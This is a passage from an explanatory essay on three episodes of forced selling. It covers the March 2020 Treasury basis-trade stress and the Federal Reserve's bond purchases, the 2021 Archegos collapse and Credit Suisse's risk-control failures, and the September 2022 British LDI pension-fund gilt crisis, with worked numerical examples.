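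The difference exists because many pension funds, insurers and mutual funds prefer futures to bonds. As Brookings' *How did COVID-19 disrupt the market for U.S. Treasury debt?* explains, a future gives exposure to Treasuries while tying up only a small fraction of the cash. That demand pushes the price of futures slightly too high. A hedge fund can sell the overpriced future, buy the bond with money borrowed through repo, and deliver the bond when the contract falls due. Barth and Kahn (2020), in *Basis Trades and Treasury Market Illiquidity*, a brief from the Office of Financial Research, write the profit as

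*F* − *P*(1 + *r*)ᵀ

where *F* is the futures price, *P* the price of the bond, *r* the repo rate per period and *T* the number of periods until delivery. A general rise or fall in bond prices hardly matters, because the fund gains on one side what it loses on the other. By the delivery date the two prices must meet, since anyone could then buy the bond and deliver it at once.

Here is an example with invented but plausible numbers. A fund buys $1 billion of Treasuries and sells futures that commit it to deliver them in three months for $1.005 billion. A repo lender lends it 98% of the purchase price, or $980 million, and charges 0.4% for the three months, or $3.9 million. Leaving out the bonds' coupons, the fund stands to make $1.1 million. That is about 0.1% of the bonds' value, but it is a return of more than 4% in a quarter on the fund's own $25 million, of which $20 million went towards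 the bonds and $5 million was a deposit at the clearing house.

Suppose markets become disorderly and futures rise by 1% while the bonds rise by only 0.6%. The fund must pay about $10 million in cash on the futures but gains only $6 million on the bonds, so its own money shrinks from $25 million to $21 million. The clearing house also raises its deposit by 30%, to $6.5 million. The fund would now need $26.6 million of its own money to keep the whole position, $5.6 million more than it has. If it has no spare cash, it must sell about $210 million of bonds and buy back the matching futures. If the repo lender also becomes nervous and lends 97% of the bonds' value instead of 98%, the fund must sell about $430 million, more than two-fifths of its holding.

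The fund was right about the prices, and would have collected its $1.1 million if it had been able to hold its position until delivery with no rise in its repo rate. Being forced out early turns a nearly certain profit into a loss. It also hurts everyone else in the trade, because the fund gets out by selling bonds and buying futures, which widens the gap that caused the margin call.

The real figures followed this pattern. Barth and Kahn found that between 28 February and 16 March, margins rose by more than 30% on futures for shorter-dated Treasuries and more than doubled on futures for the longest-dated bonds. Futures prices rose faster than bond prices. Hedge funds' short positions in Treasury futures fell from $774 billion on 18 February to $684 billion on 17 March. Not all of these positions were part of the basis trade, since funds also sell futures for other reasons.

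The trade had grown quickly. *Hedge Funds and the Treasury Cash-Futures Disconnect* (Barth and Kahn, 2021), a fuller study, estimates that it peaked at between $400 billion and $500 billion and took up more than a quarter of dealers' repo lending. Hedge funds' total exposure to Treasuries almost doubled, from $1.06 trillion at the end of 2017 to $2.02 trillion in September 2019.

Bank reform may have contributed to the growth of this trade at hedge funds. After 2008, regulators limited large banks' assets to roughly 20 times their own money. Hedge funds had no similar limit, and their leverage in Treasuries depended only on how much a repo lender would advance. If the lender advanced 98% of a bond's value, a fund could hold bonds worth 50 times its own money. The trade is hardly worth doing without very high leverage, so Barth and Kahn think it probably moved from banks to hedge funds. They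 mention press reports that bank traders who ran the trade had left to run it at hedge funds. They also name other possible causes, such as weaker foreign demand for Treasuries, and could not tell which mattered most.

### How much did the hedge funds contribute?

In the first days of April 2020, Schrimpf and colleagues described the turmoil as a classic margin spiral, driven by funds that could not meet their margin calls. They thought the basis trade was likely only a small part of it, because funds using other leveraged strategies were also cutting their positions.

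Later data made the hedge funds look less central. Barth and Kahn (2021) estimate from confidential regulatory filings that the large basis traders sold between $91 billion and $105 billion of Treasuries from the end of February to the end of March. Foreign holders sold far more, nearly $420 billion according to estimates cited by the ICI, the trade body of American investment funds. That was about four times what bond mutual funds sold. The ICI has an interest in showing that its members were not the main sellers, but it relies on outside research and a Federal Reserve report.

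| Sellers | Estimated net sales of Treasuries, March 2020 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge funds leaving the basis trade | almost $90 billion | Financial Stability Board |
| Large basis traders | $91–105 billion | Barth and Kahn, 2021 |
| Foreign holders | about $257 billion, of which $147 billion by official bodies | Barth and Kahn, 2020 |
| Foreign holders | almost $300 billion, about a fifth of it by official bodies | Financial Stability Board |
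| Foreign holders | nearly $420 billion, more than half of it by official bodies | ICI |

The groups overlap. A good part of the "foreign" selling came through offshore financial centres, where some hedge funds are legally based, so a fund managed in New York could appear in the statistics as foreign.

In a passage that the historian Tooze (2020) quotes, the Federal Reserve concluded that hedge funds may have contributed notably to the turbulence, but that the evidence for them as the primary driver "remains weak". Vissing-Jorgensen attributes the jump in yields to urgent needs for cash among mutual funds, foreign official agencies and hedge funds.

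Barth and Kahn's 2020 brief tests the role of basis traders by comparing bond prices rather than adding up sales. Only some Treasuries can be delivered into a given futures contract, and normally one of them is the cheapest to deliver, so basis traders concentrate on that bond. If their selling had caused the disruption, that bond should have fallen further than similar bonds that cannot be delivered. Instead, its premium over those bonds grew during March. Barth and Kahn also knew of no hedge fund that had defaulted on the trade. In 2021 they concluded that the funds' retreat was more likely a consequence of the stress than its main cause.

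The test shows that the bonds hedge funds sold held up better than others, perhaps because dealers could easily hedge them with futures. This does not quite clear the hedge funds, because the test cannot show what happened to the rest of the market once those bonds had filled dealers' balance sheets. Kashyap, Stein and colleagues (2025) focus on this indirect damage in *Treasury Market Dysfunction and the Role of the Central Bank*. In their model, hedge funds that have to leave the basis trade pass their bonds to dealers, who then have less room for ordinary trading and repo lending, so costs rise even for investors who took no part in the trade. They add that banning hedge funds from the market would not remove the danger, because pension funds and insurers would still want futures and some other kind of firm would step in to sell them.

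On the evidence so far, hedge funds accounted for about $100 billion of total sales several times that size. They were not the main cause, but they could have become one. On 17 March they still had $684 billion of futures sold, and the Federal Reserve was about to start buying bonds on a very large scale. Barth and Kahn judge that without the Fed's intervention the funds would probably have amplified the stress. *Hedge funds and the Treasury cash-futures basis trade* (Barth and Kahn, 2025) reports that the trade has since grown well beyond its earlier peak, with gross exposures at times passing $1 trillion.

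### The Federal Reserve buys the bonds itself

The Federal Reserve first offered to lend dealers large amounts through repo, but they borrowed relatively little. Schrimpf and colleagues explain that the dealers' problem was too many bonds rather than too little funding, and borrowing against the bonds would not have taken them off their balance sheets.

The Federal Reserve responded by buying more than $1 trillion of Treasuries in the first quarter of 2020, most of it in the second half of March. Kashyap and colleagues put the total from the start of March to the end of May at about $1.6 trillion, including $362 billion in one week. On 23 March the Fed dropped the limit on its purchases and promised to buy as much as smooth trading required. It also lent to banks so that they could buy assets from money market funds, supplied dollars to foreign central banks, and announced that it would buy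 corporate bonds. Other central banks acted too. The assets of central banks in the G7, the group of seven large rich economies, grew by $7 trillion in eight months, compared with about $3 trillion in the year after Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008.

The Federal Reserve's announcements were enough to start a recovery in some markets but not in others. Corporate bonds began to recover on 23 March, the day it announced its programme for them, although it did not buy any in the open market until 12 May. Treasuries did not respond in the same way to the announcement of 15 March, and Vissing-Jorgensen finds that their yields came down only when purchases increased on 19 March. In an earlier presentation, *Bond markets in Spring 2020 and the response of the Federal Reserve*, Vissing-Jorgensen (2020) had noted that a central bank can stop a run without buying anything, but has to buy a great deal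 to supply cash to those who need it. A backstop may persuade investors to stay if they are only afraid that others will leave first, but those who have to meet a margin call that day still have to sell.

The Financial Stability Board judges it "highly likely" that the stress would have worsened significantly if central banks had not intervened, and that companies would then have struggled to raise money. This can't be tested directly, but the timing of the recovery in Treasuries supports it. The Board also warns that investors may now be less careful to hold enough cash because they expect another rescue, and that the central banks' purchases did not address the weaknesses behind the turmoil.

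The rescue was also hard to end. The stated reason for the purchases shifted from restoring market order to supporting the economy, and they continued long after trading returned to normal. Kashyap and colleagues cite an estimate that the whole programme cut the value of the profits the Federal Reserve pays to the Treasury by about $800 billion, because interest rates later rose. Much of that cost came from monetary policy rather than the March emergency, but the Federal Reserve never clearly separated the two. Kashyap and colleagues propose that next time it buy bonds and sell futures against them. The central bank would then take over the basis trade from the hedge funds and relieve the dealers, without being exposed to a rise in interest rates. The obvious objection is that this would insure the funds against the main risk of their trade, which the researchers try to address by leaving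 the funds with part of the loss.

Banks, the main concern of the reforms after 2008, held up. They entered the crisis with more capital and cash than in 2008, met companies' demands for credit, and took in new deposits as savers looked for safety. American banks gained about $476 billion of deposits during March. Fear that a large bank might fail did not freeze lending as it had in 2008, and clearing houses also held up. The Financial Stability Board credits the reforms for much of this. It also notes that banks were unwilling or unable to expand their trading when markets most needed it. The new limits on leverage may have been one reason, since rules that keep banks from taking on too much in good times can also stop them from buying in a sell-off.

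### What officials had already published

Most of the individual weaknesses were in print before 2020. The Financial Stability Board's review cites a series of earlier reports:

- In January 2017 the Board itself had made recommendations on funds that offer daily withdrawals while holding assets that are hard to sell, and on funds that use leverage.
- The Bank of England had discussed risks of this kind in its stability reports of December 2015, November 2018 and December 2019. In July 2017 it had also published a simulation of how investment funds could spread stress through the market for corporate bonds.
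- The IMF's stability report of October 2019 had dealt with the effects of a long period of low interest rates. The review cites it in explaining why heavily indebted companies and investors in search of higher returns had become more vulnerable to a sudden change of mood.

Officials also knew that dealers had less capacity to trade. A committee of central banks had studied this in January 2016, and the review describes somewhat thinner trading in normal times as an expected result of making banks safer.

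Rates on repo loans had already jumped suddenly in September 2019, six months before the March 2020 sell-off. By December, economists at the Bank for International Settlements had linked part of the strain to hedge funds borrowing to finance trades between Treasuries and derivatives. Schrimpf and colleagues call the event, in retrospect, "a canary in the coal mine". The Federal Reserve calmed rates by lending more in the repo market, but Schrimpf and colleagues suggest that plentiful central bank funding may also make this kind of leverage cheaper to maintain.

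None of the earlier work that the review cites considered the different sellers and the dealers together. The Bank of England's simulation dealt with corporate bonds. The recommendations on funds covered whether a fund could meet withdrawals from its own liquid assets. A sensible manager would prepare for withdrawals by holding some Treasuries, and a foreign central bank would have relied on Treasuries in its reserves in the same way. Each plan was reasonable as long as the others did not sell in the same week, because dealers had a fixed capacity to handle everyone's sales. After the event, the Financial Stability Board listed as an open question whether the assets that firms hold for emergencies "can be easily monetised in stress". It described the work needed to understand the system as a whole as exploratory.

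No one had the power to act on the whole problem. The Board's recommendations were not binding, and the Board said national reforms for investment funds were at an earlier stage than those for banks. Letting dealers hold more Treasuries would have meant loosening the leverage limits that helped keep banks safe that March.

Officials could see that hedge funds' Treasury positions were large and concentrated in few hands, but not how quickly lenders could force those funds to sell. Public data showed that hedge funds had sold more than $800 billion of Treasury futures at the peak in 2019. Regulatory filings showed that, in mid-2019, the 25 largest American hedge funds did half of the industry's borrowing with less than 14% of its net assets. But the Office of Financial Research began collecting details of repo loans only in October 2019, and only for loans that passed through a clearing house,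 which most hedge fund borrowing probably did not. As late as July 2020, Barth and Kahn wrote that they needed more detailed data to tell whether basis traders had borrowed overnight or for the full life of the trade.

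## March 2021: the collapse of Archegos

Archegos Capital Management was a private New York firm that invested the fortune of its founder, Bill Hwang. In the last week of March 2021 it could not meet its margin calls, and the banks that had financed it together lost more than $10 billion. Unlike the hedge funds in the Treasury basis trade, Archegos did not have to report its borrowing to regulators, and each of its banks knew for certain only about the bets it had financed itself.

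### A family office outside the reporting rules

Hwang had previously run a hedge fund called Tiger Asia. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), an inquiry by the law firm Paul, Weiss for the bank's board, describes an insider trading case that ended in 2012 with a guilty plea to wire fraud and a settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The fund then returned its outside investors' money and became a family office, a firm that manages one family's wealth, with about $500 million.

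The change took the firm out of the reporting system. Advisers to family offices do not have to file Form PF, the confidential return required of large hedge fund advisers. *Leverage and derivatives* (2022), a study by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), explains that European fund rules contain a similar exemption, because family offices do not normally raise money from outsiders. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to protect a fund's investors, but it does nothing to protect the banks that lend to a family office or anyone else who owns the same shares. ESMA cites an estimate that family offices managed about $5.9 trillion at the end of 2019.

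Archegos's net assets fell by 53% in 2017 and by 44% in 2019, but grew quickly to almost $10 billion by the end of 2020. According to Hedgeweek's *Hwang sentenced to 18 years for Archegos collapse*, at its peak it managed $36 billion and had $160 billion of exposure, mostly to a few media and technology companies.

### How swaps hid the shareholdings

Archegos built most of this exposure with total return swaps. In a total return swap, the bank pays the client any gain on a share and collects any loss from the client, who never owns the share. The client puts up initial margin and pays the bank for the financing. The bank usually buys the share itself to avoid losing money when the price rises.

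That margin determines the client's leverage. At a margin of 20%, $100 million supports $500 million of swaps. At 7.5%, the rate Archegos later obtained from Credit Suisse, it supports $1.33 billion.

Archegos could use its gains immediately to buy more swaps. If a share rose by 10%, the bank paid Archegos $10 million on every $100 million of swaps. At a 7.5% margin, that was enough for another $133 million of swaps on the same share, and the bank would buy the same amount of the shares as a hedge. If the share was thinly traded, the bank's buying could push up the price and give Archegos another gain. ESMA describes one share that rose by 80% in about six weeks while Archegos was rapidly adding to its swaps, and concludes that the swaps were likely the cause.

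Because the banks owned the shares, Archegos did not have to disclose its stakes. An American investor who owns more than 5% of a company must say so publicly, but the rule did not count swaps. The banks disclosed their own holdings, so to an outsider it looked as if several banks owned shares in the same company. By the end of March 2021, according to an SEC complaint that ESMA cites, Archegos had swaps and shares equivalent to more than half the stock of each of five companies.

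Swaps also suited the banks because, under the capital rules adopted after 2008, a loan to buy shares uses more of a bank's capital and funding than a swap hedged with the same shares. The Bank of England reported in 2017 that this difference was one suggested reason for the growth of swap financing. Officials therefore knew that the business was growing and had a possible explanation for it, but they did not know that a single client was using swaps on this scale.

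### The final week

On Monday 22 March, the share price of ViacomCBS, Archegos's largest position, fell by 6.7%, and kept falling. On Tuesday Archegos still had over $600 million more at Credit Suisse than the required margin. By Wednesday this excess was gone and Archegos owed another $175 million, which it paid. The same day Tencent Music, another large position, fell by 20%. Credit Suisse calculated that it would have to ask for $2.7 billion more on Thursday. On Wednesday evening Archegos told the bank that it could not meet Thursday's margin calls from any of its lenders.

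On Thursday evening, Archegos told its banks on a joint call that it had $120 billion of gross exposure and only $9–10 billion of its own money left. Its leverage was therefore at least 12, up from between 4 and 5 when the fund was at its peak. Losses had wiped out most of its capital, which was enough to raise its leverage that far, even without new positions. Archegos asked the banks for a standstill, in which none of them would declare a default while it sold its positions gradually.

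The banks refused, and on Friday 26 March Credit Suisse declared Archegos in default. Several banks sold the shares they had held as hedges, and two of the shares fell by more than 27% that day. According to ESMA, the banks reported losses of $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse, $2.9 billion at Nomura, $0.9 billion each at Morgan Stanley and UBS, and $0.3 billion at Mitsubishi UFJ, a total of $10.5 billion. Banks that were slower to sell tended to lose more.

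### The same position at five banks

A simplified example shows why each bank could think its margin was ample. Suppose a client has $10 billion of swaps on one company's shares at each of five banks. Each bank holds $2 billion of margin and has bought $10 billion of the shares as a hedge. If the client defaults, each bank plans to sell $0.4 billion of its shares a day, which would take 25 days.

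The market can absorb only $0.4 billion a day in total, so the five banks need 125 days to sell their $50 billion. No bank can calculate the 125 days from its own books, because it does not know that the other four also have positions to sell, or how large those positions are.

Now suppose that each day of selling lowers the price by 0.5% of its starting level. A bank selling alone would bring the price down by 12.5% over 25 days, and on average would sell at 6.25% below the starting price. It would lose $625 million, less than a third of its margin. With all five banks selling, the price ends up 62.5% lower. How much each bank loses depends on its place in the queue:

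| Order of sale | Average fall in price when the bank sells | Loss on $10 billion of shares | Loss beyond the $2 billion margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.25% | $0.6 billion | none |
| Second | 18.75% | $1.9 billion | none |
| Third | 31.25% | $3.1 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Fourth | 43.75% | $4.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Fifth | 56.25% | $5.6 billion | $3.6 billion |

If the banks instead sold together at the same pace, each would lose about $1.1 billion beyond its margin. The fourth and fifth banks would be much better off, but the first two would give up the chance to lose nothing, so any bank that expects to sell quickly has a reason to refuse a standstill.

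The law did not require the banks that sold quickly to wait. Investors in the companies concerned sued Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, accusing them of using what they knew about Archegos's troubles to sell billions of dollars of shares early. Stempel reports that a federal appeals court unanimously rejected the claims in September 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Morgan Stanley, Goldman Prevail in Archegos-Tied Claims Appeal* (2025) explains that the banks owed Archegos no special duty of loyalty because they had dealt with it at arm's length.

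A bank can ask for extra margin when a client's position is large compared with daily trading in the share. In the example, even a careful bank would base that charge on a 25-day sale. ESMA similarly says that such charges might not have captured the full risk unless the banks had known about Archegos's similar positions elsewhere.

### What Credit Suisse already knew

Credit Suisse could not see all of Archegos's positions, but it had more than enough information to protect itself better. Paul, Weiss and its advisers investigated the losses for the bank, conducting over 80 interviews and collecting more than 10 million documents and other records. Because the bank commissioned the inquiry, the finding that no employee acted illegally or with ill intent deserves some caution. There is less reason to doubt the inquiry's account of the bank's mistakes, since it is harsh on the bank.

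Until 2019, Archegos put up an average margin of 20% on its swaps with Credit Suisse. That year it asked for a lower rate, saying that another bank charged less, and Credit Suisse agreed to 7.5%. The lower rate was defensible at the time. Most of the swaps were then bets on falling prices, which partly offset shares that Archegos held elsewhere at the bank. Credit Suisse calculated that the total margin it held from Archegos was nearly three times what it stood to lose in a severe market fall. It also kept the right to demand more margin at short notice.

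Over the next year Archegos switched its swaps to bets on rising prices, which removed the reason for the low margin rate, but the bank did not restore the old rate. It also did not use its right to demand more margin when a position grew too large for the market, although positions regularly did. The margin on each swap was fixed in dollars at the start, so it shrank as a percentage of the position's value whenever the share price rose. By September 2020 the average margin was 5.9%.

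The bank's own risk measures showed Archegos over its limits well before the collapse. One measure estimated how much the bank could lose if Archegos defaulted, leaving out the least likely 5% of outcomes. By April 2020 this was more than ten times its $20 million limit, and by August it was almost $530 million. But in January the bank had changed how it calculated this measure, and staff had come to distrust the figures for all clients. A separate estimate, of losses if share prices fell severely, passed $600 million in July, against a limit of $250 million. The business side then persuaded the risk staff to use a milder scenario, called "Bad Week", but on 1 September Archegos was still at nearly twice the limit.

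Credit Suisse had a warning about this kind of failure in March 2020, when it lost $214 million on the default of another hedge fund, Malachite. It then set up a committee to examine clients that brought in little revenue relative to their risk. The committee discussed Archegos at its first meeting, in September 2020, where it heard that the firm had never missed a margin call, even that spring. It set no deadline for bringing Archegos back within its limits and did not discuss it again for almost six months. In the meantime, the bank cut Archegos's credit rating and raised both of its risk limits.

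In February 2021, engineers calculated that applying Credit Suisse's usual rules to Archegos's swaps would require another $3 billion of margin. The inquiry found no evidence that the head of the business's risk unit, who had previously handled Archegos as a salesperson, passed this figure on to the bank's independent risk department. The unit instead proposed gentler terms that would have raised $1.3 billion at once. Archegos ignored the proposal and, while the bank waited for an answer, asked for the return of past gains that it had left there as a cushion. Credit Suisse paid it $2.4 billion between 11 and 19 March. Both the business and the risk department approved the payments, and a week later the bank had lost more than twice that amount.

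Managers repeatedly worried that Archegos would take its business elsewhere. When risk staff suggested asking for another $1 billion of margin, the business side replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". A bank that tightened its terms alone could lose the client to a more lenient one, so competition weakened the one safeguard that did not depend on regulators.

In February 2021 a junior analyst worried that other banks held the same positions and might force Archegos to sell if they also raised margins. The analyst told colleagues and managers. The risk department already had figures from Archegos showing that the firm's five largest positions came to 175% of its net assets, but the department did not insist on learning how much the other banks held, and it did not raise the matter at the committee's March meeting.

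The inquiry goes slightly too far in saying that the bank's staff had "all the information necessary" to understand the danger. They did not know the total across all the banks, and the analyst's concern shows why the total mattered. By February, a prudent demand for margin might have set off the collapse. But the positions would have been smaller than in late March, and Credit Suisse could have acted long before February on what was in its own books. A supervisor would have had good reason to intervene from looking at Credit Suisse alone.

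### What regulators' data already contained

European regulators had some of the missing information. Since the post-2008 reforms, firms in the European Union have had to report every derivatives trade to central databases. ESMA searched the reports for 2020 and 2021 and found hundreds of trades between Archegos and eight firms in six banking groups.

Archegos's swaps grew by about 180% over 2020. From mid-January to mid-March 2021, its swaps with banks still reporting to the EU grew by about 365%. On 26 February, five shares made up 80% of its bets on rising prices. By 17 March, its swaps on one share were 35 times their level the previous August. The banks updated the value of the swaps daily, and ESMA could see that value peak on 23 March and fall below zero three days later.

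ESMA concludes that warning signs were visible two months before the default. It published this in May 2022, fourteen months after the default, and there were several reasons why nobody had put the picture together in time:

- The databases recorded trades, not clients. To see Archegos's total, somebody had to pick out its trades at every bank and add them up, and without a Form PF return there was no record of the firm's own capital to compare the total with.
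- The data were split between countries. British banks had reported most of the trades, but they stopped reporting to the EU at the end of 2020, just before the fastest growth. On paper, Archegos's exposure suddenly fell.
- The United States had no equivalent reports. Its rules for swaps on single shares took effect only in November 2021, twelve years after the leading governments had agreed on such reporting.
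- ESMA had no established way of analysing different kinds of reports together. It listed this as work still to be done.

Even with the data, Archegos would have been harder to pick out than the study suggests, because ESMA already knew which name to search for. A fair test would apply the same criteria to every client in the databases and count how many others had fast-growing, concentrated positions but caused no trouble. The study does not do this, so we can't tell how many false alarms would have come with an alert about Archegos. In the EU data, its position in the fastest-growing share was a little over 3% of the shares available to trade, or almost two days' trading. That alone would hardly have alarmed anyone, because the danger lay in the total across all the banks.

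Risk officers also doubted that such data would prevent a repeat, according to *Emir data may have exposed Archegos, but not in real time*, an article on the trade news site Risk.net. Only supervisors could see the reports on a particular client, so the banks setting the margins would have learned nothing unless a supervisor warned them. The growth had also happened within about two months, so a quarterly review could have missed it entirely. Monthly totals by client would probably have been frequent enough for someone to notice and telephone the banks.

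### The case against Hwang

In July 2024 a Manhattan jury convicted Hwang of racketeering conspiracy, securities fraud, market manipulation and wire fraud. It also convicted the finance chief, Patrick Halligan. *Statement Of U.S. Attorney Damian Williams On The Convictions Of Bill Hwang*, from the Southern District of New York, says the two lied to banks, including about Archegos's positions, to obtain capital that they then used to inflate share prices. The defence had argued that the trading was disastrous but legal.

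The judge sentenced Hwang to 18 years in prison in November 2024 and, according to Investment Executive, ordered him to pay more than $9 billion in restitution. Halligan received eight years. Archegos's director of risk, who testified for the prosecution, avoided prison. Law360's *USA v. HWANG* reports that Hwang asked the court in December 2025 to cancel the restitution order because the judge's clerk had accepted a job with a law firm that represents Morgan Stanley. Basil's *Archegos’ Bill Hwang requests pardon for massive fraud* (2026) reports that he has also applied for a presidential pardon. The Justice Department generally waits for appeals to finish before acting on such requests, according to The Edge Singapore. In March 2026 the SEC, which has a separate civil case, described settlement talks with Hwang as "very productive", according to Hoodline's *Wall Street’s Fallen Whale Bill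 Hwang Inches Toward SEC Deal In Manhattan* (2026).

The verdict confirms that Archegos deceived its banks, which the Credit Suisse inquiry had called likely in 2021. The deception only partly excuses the banks, because Credit Suisse could see that Archegos had breached its limits for months, whether or not Archegos was honest. But because Archegos lied, asking it about its other positions was a poor safeguard. The trade reports that ESMA used came from the banks, so Archegos could not have falsified them by lying to its lenders.

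Building large positions quietly was not in itself a crime. Bloomberg Law's *Morgan Stanley, Goldman Get Receptive Judges in Archegos Appeal* (2025) reports that at a May 2025 hearing in the investors' lawsuit, the judges said that ordinary investors might find the practice troubling, but that the SEC allowed such swaps. An honest firm could have built the same exposure at several banks without any of them knowing the total.

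### Was it a systemic event?

ESMA judges that the collapse did not affect financial stability. The losses stayed with a small number of banks, all of which had enough capital to absorb them, and no central bank had to provide a backstop. Prosecutors called the collapse a "national calamity" (The Korea Times, 2024), but they were asking for a 21-year sentence at the time.

The strongest counterargument is the fate of Credit Suisse, which bore more than half of the reported losses. Losing that much must have weakened the bank, and UBS took it over in an emergency rescue in March 2023. But Credit Suisse survived for two years after the loss and had many other troubles, so Archegos was at most one of several causes of the rescue.

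ESMA attributes the limited damage to well-capitalised banks and calm markets. The post-2008 reforms deserve some credit for the banks' capital, but the calm markets were luck. A year earlier, dealers had been struggling to absorb sales even of Treasuries, and several large banks dumping the same shares would have added to the strain. *Evaluating market risk from leveraged derivative exposures* (Jukonis, 2022), a European Central Bank working paper, notes that dealer banks' losses can amplify a fall in the market when their portfolios overlap, and proposes a way to simulate those losses from detailed data on banks' positions.

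Archegos was therefore not a systemic crisis, although the fire sale worked in the same way as one, so it is less clear that a macroprudential body should have caught it. The firm's exposure peaked at $160 billion, less than half the size of the Treasury basis trade, and most of it was in a few companies' shares, not in bonds that the whole system relied on for cash. A macroprudential body could have had all the facts and still reasonably decided that other dangers were more pressing. The banks' own supervisors had less excuse, because they are supposed to prevent losses like the $5.5 billion one bank suffered.

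## September 2022: British pension funds and the government bond market

Eighteen months after Archegos collapsed, forced selling hit a government bond market again, this time in Britain. The sellers were funds that pension schemes had invested in to reduce risk. The Bank of England had tested part of this business in 2018 and found no major weakness.

### Why pension schemes borrowed to buy bonds

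A defined-benefit pension scheme promises its members a set income in retirement, however its investments perform. The cost of that promise today depends on interest rates. To pay someone £100 in 20 years' time, a scheme needs £55 now if long-term government bonds yield 3%, but £67 if they yield 2%. A fall in yields can therefore push a scheme into deficit even if its investments hold their value.

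Long-dated gilts (British government bonds) protect against this because they gain value when yields fall. But gilts alone are unlikely to close a deficit, so schemes in deficit also have reason to hold shares and other assets that may earn more. More than 40% of schemes were in deficit in August 2021, according to a 5 October letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee from the Bank's then deputy governor for financial stability (Cunliffe, 2022).

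Liability-driven investment (LDI) let pension schemes hold more gilts while keeping some of their money in shares and other assets. A scheme put money into an LDI fund, which borrowed more, mostly through repo, and bought gilts with the total. *Financial Stability and Monetary Policy* (Wilkins, 2024), a paper by a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), puts the assets in British LDI strategies at about £1.4 trillion at the end of 2021.

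When yields rise, the value of a typical scheme's pension promises falls by more than the value of its assets, so the scheme is better off. But the LDI fund's gilts also fall in price, and its lenders want more collateral at once. The scheme can't use its gain to pay them, because the gain is a reduction in the value of pensions due over the coming decades. Alfaro, Bahaj and colleagues (2024), in *LASH risk and Interest Rates*, call this "liquidity after solvency hedging" risk, the risk that a hedge requires cash just when the institution's solvency is improving.

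### The slow route from the schemes to the funds

Large schemes had their own accounts with an LDI manager, while smaller ones shared pooled funds, each typically used by more than 20 schemes. Pooled funds made up only 10–15% of the LDI market but were the hardest to supply with cash, according to *Risks from leverage*, a speech by the Bank's executive director for financial stability (Breeden, 2022).

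If a pooled fund needed money, its manager had to ask every scheme separately. The trustees of each scheme might have to give formal approval and then sell other assets to raise the cash. Breeden says that schemes typically had a week to pay, and sometimes two. Hall (2023), another member of the FPC, described in a speech how trustees could review the performance of their other assets and the size of the deficit at their regular meetings without making sure that they could meet a sudden call for capital.

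Even a scheme with cash available had reasons to withhold it. It could lose no more than it had invested in the fund, so it might prefer to let the fund fail. It might also wait to see whether the other schemes paid first.

Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker (2024), in *What caused the LDI crisis?*, give an example of how this arrangement could cause trouble for a scheme with plenty of assets. A scheme has £100 and wants £150 of gilts. It puts £30 into an LDI fund, which borrows £120 to buy them, and keeps the other £70 elsewhere. If gilts fall by 20%, the fund's holding is worth £120, exactly what it owes, so the scheme's £30 is gone. The scheme still has its £70, but the fund's lenders have no claim on it. If the scheme had instead borrowed £50 directly, its lenders would still have had £120 of gilts as security for the £50 loan after the same fall. In a comment below the article, a reader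 objects that British rules seem to let pension schemes borrow only to cover temporary cash shortages, so schemes may not have had this choice.

### How a rise in yields forces sales

For example, a fund with £50 of its own money and £50 of debt holds £100 of gilts, so its leverage is 2. If the gilts have 20 years to run, a rise in yields of one percentage point cuts their value by about 20%, to £80. The fund still owes £50, so only £30 of its own money is left and its leverage is 2.7. To get back to 2, it must sell £20 of gilts and use the proceeds to repay debt. If the schemes paid in £10 instead, the fund could repay £10 of debt and keep all its gilts.

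With larger rises the fund's position gets worse quickly (the figures ignore the slightly smaller loss on each further point):

| Rise in yields | Value of gilts | Fund's own money | Leverage | Sales needed to return to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | £90 | £40 | 2.3 | £10 |
| 1 point | £80 | £30 | 2.7 | £20 |
| 1.5 points | £70 | £20 | 3.5 | £30 |
| 2 points | £60 | £10 | 6 | £40 |
| 2.5 points | £50 | £0 | – | everything |

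A small fund can sell £20 of gilts without affecting anyone else. But suppose that funds like this one hold £200 billion of gilts between them, roughly Breeden's figure for the size of pooled LDI funds, and that every £10 billion they sell raises yields by 0.1 percentage points, a number invented for this example. A one-point rise in yields costs the funds £40 billion. At a leverage of 2, a fund has to sell £1 of gilts for every £1 it loses, so they sell £40 billion, which raises yields by another 0.4 points. Their remaining £120 billion of gilts then lose £9.6 billion, so they have to sell another £9.6 billion. Each round of sales is smaller than the last, and yields settle about 1.5 points above where they started.

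If the market is thinner and every £10 billion of sales adds 0.2 points, yields end up 2.4 points higher. By then, a fund that was too slow to sell would have almost none of its own money left. If it defaulted, the banks that had lent to it would take its gilts and might sell them too.

### From 23 September to 14 October

On Friday 23 September 2022 the government announced a package of unfunded tax cuts, soon known as the mini-budget, without the usual independent costings. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2022), Cunliffe said the Bank had known some of the measures in advance but had not received a full briefing.

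Long-term gilt yields rose by 0.3 percentage points that day, and LDI managers told the Bank that they would be worried if this continued. On Monday the thirty-year yield rose by another 0.5 percentage points. The managers warned that they would have to sell large amounts of gilts if conditions kept worsening. Taken at face value, their reports implied at least £50 billion of extra sales in a short time, in a market where investors normally traded £12 billion a day.

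Yields fell by 0.2 percentage points on Tuesday morning, then rose by 0.67 percentage points before the evening. Several managers told the Bank that many of their funds would soon owe more than they owned and would probably have to start winding up the next morning. Bank staff worked through the night on a rescue.

Cunliffe told MPs that yields had risen by about 1.3 percentage points in effectively three working days, although he also gives a figure of 1.6 in his letter. The largest one-day rise between 2000 and that week had been 0.29 points. Wilkins calculates that the 1.3-point rise took 24% off the price of a thirty-year gilt. Index-linked gilts, whose payments rise with inflation, lost 38%. LDI investors faced an estimated £66 billion of collateral calls between 23 and 28 September but sold less than £5 billion of gilts, because so few buyers were willing to trade.

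At 11 a.m. on Wednesday 28 September, the Bank announced that it would buy long-dated gilts every weekday until 14 October. It was prepared to buy up to £5 billion a day, or £65 billion over 13 days, according to Central Banking's *Gilts debacle exposes financial stability risks*. The Treasury agreed to cover any losses. The thirty-year yield fell by more than one percentage point that day.

The Bank needed to buy much less than it had offered to. In the first six auctions it accepted £3.7 billion of the £10.4 billion of gilts that investors wanted to sell, because it paid only prices meant to attract those who really needed cash. The Bank's announcement by itself brought most of the immediate calm, unlike the Federal Reserve's first announcement in March 2020, but the calm did not last.

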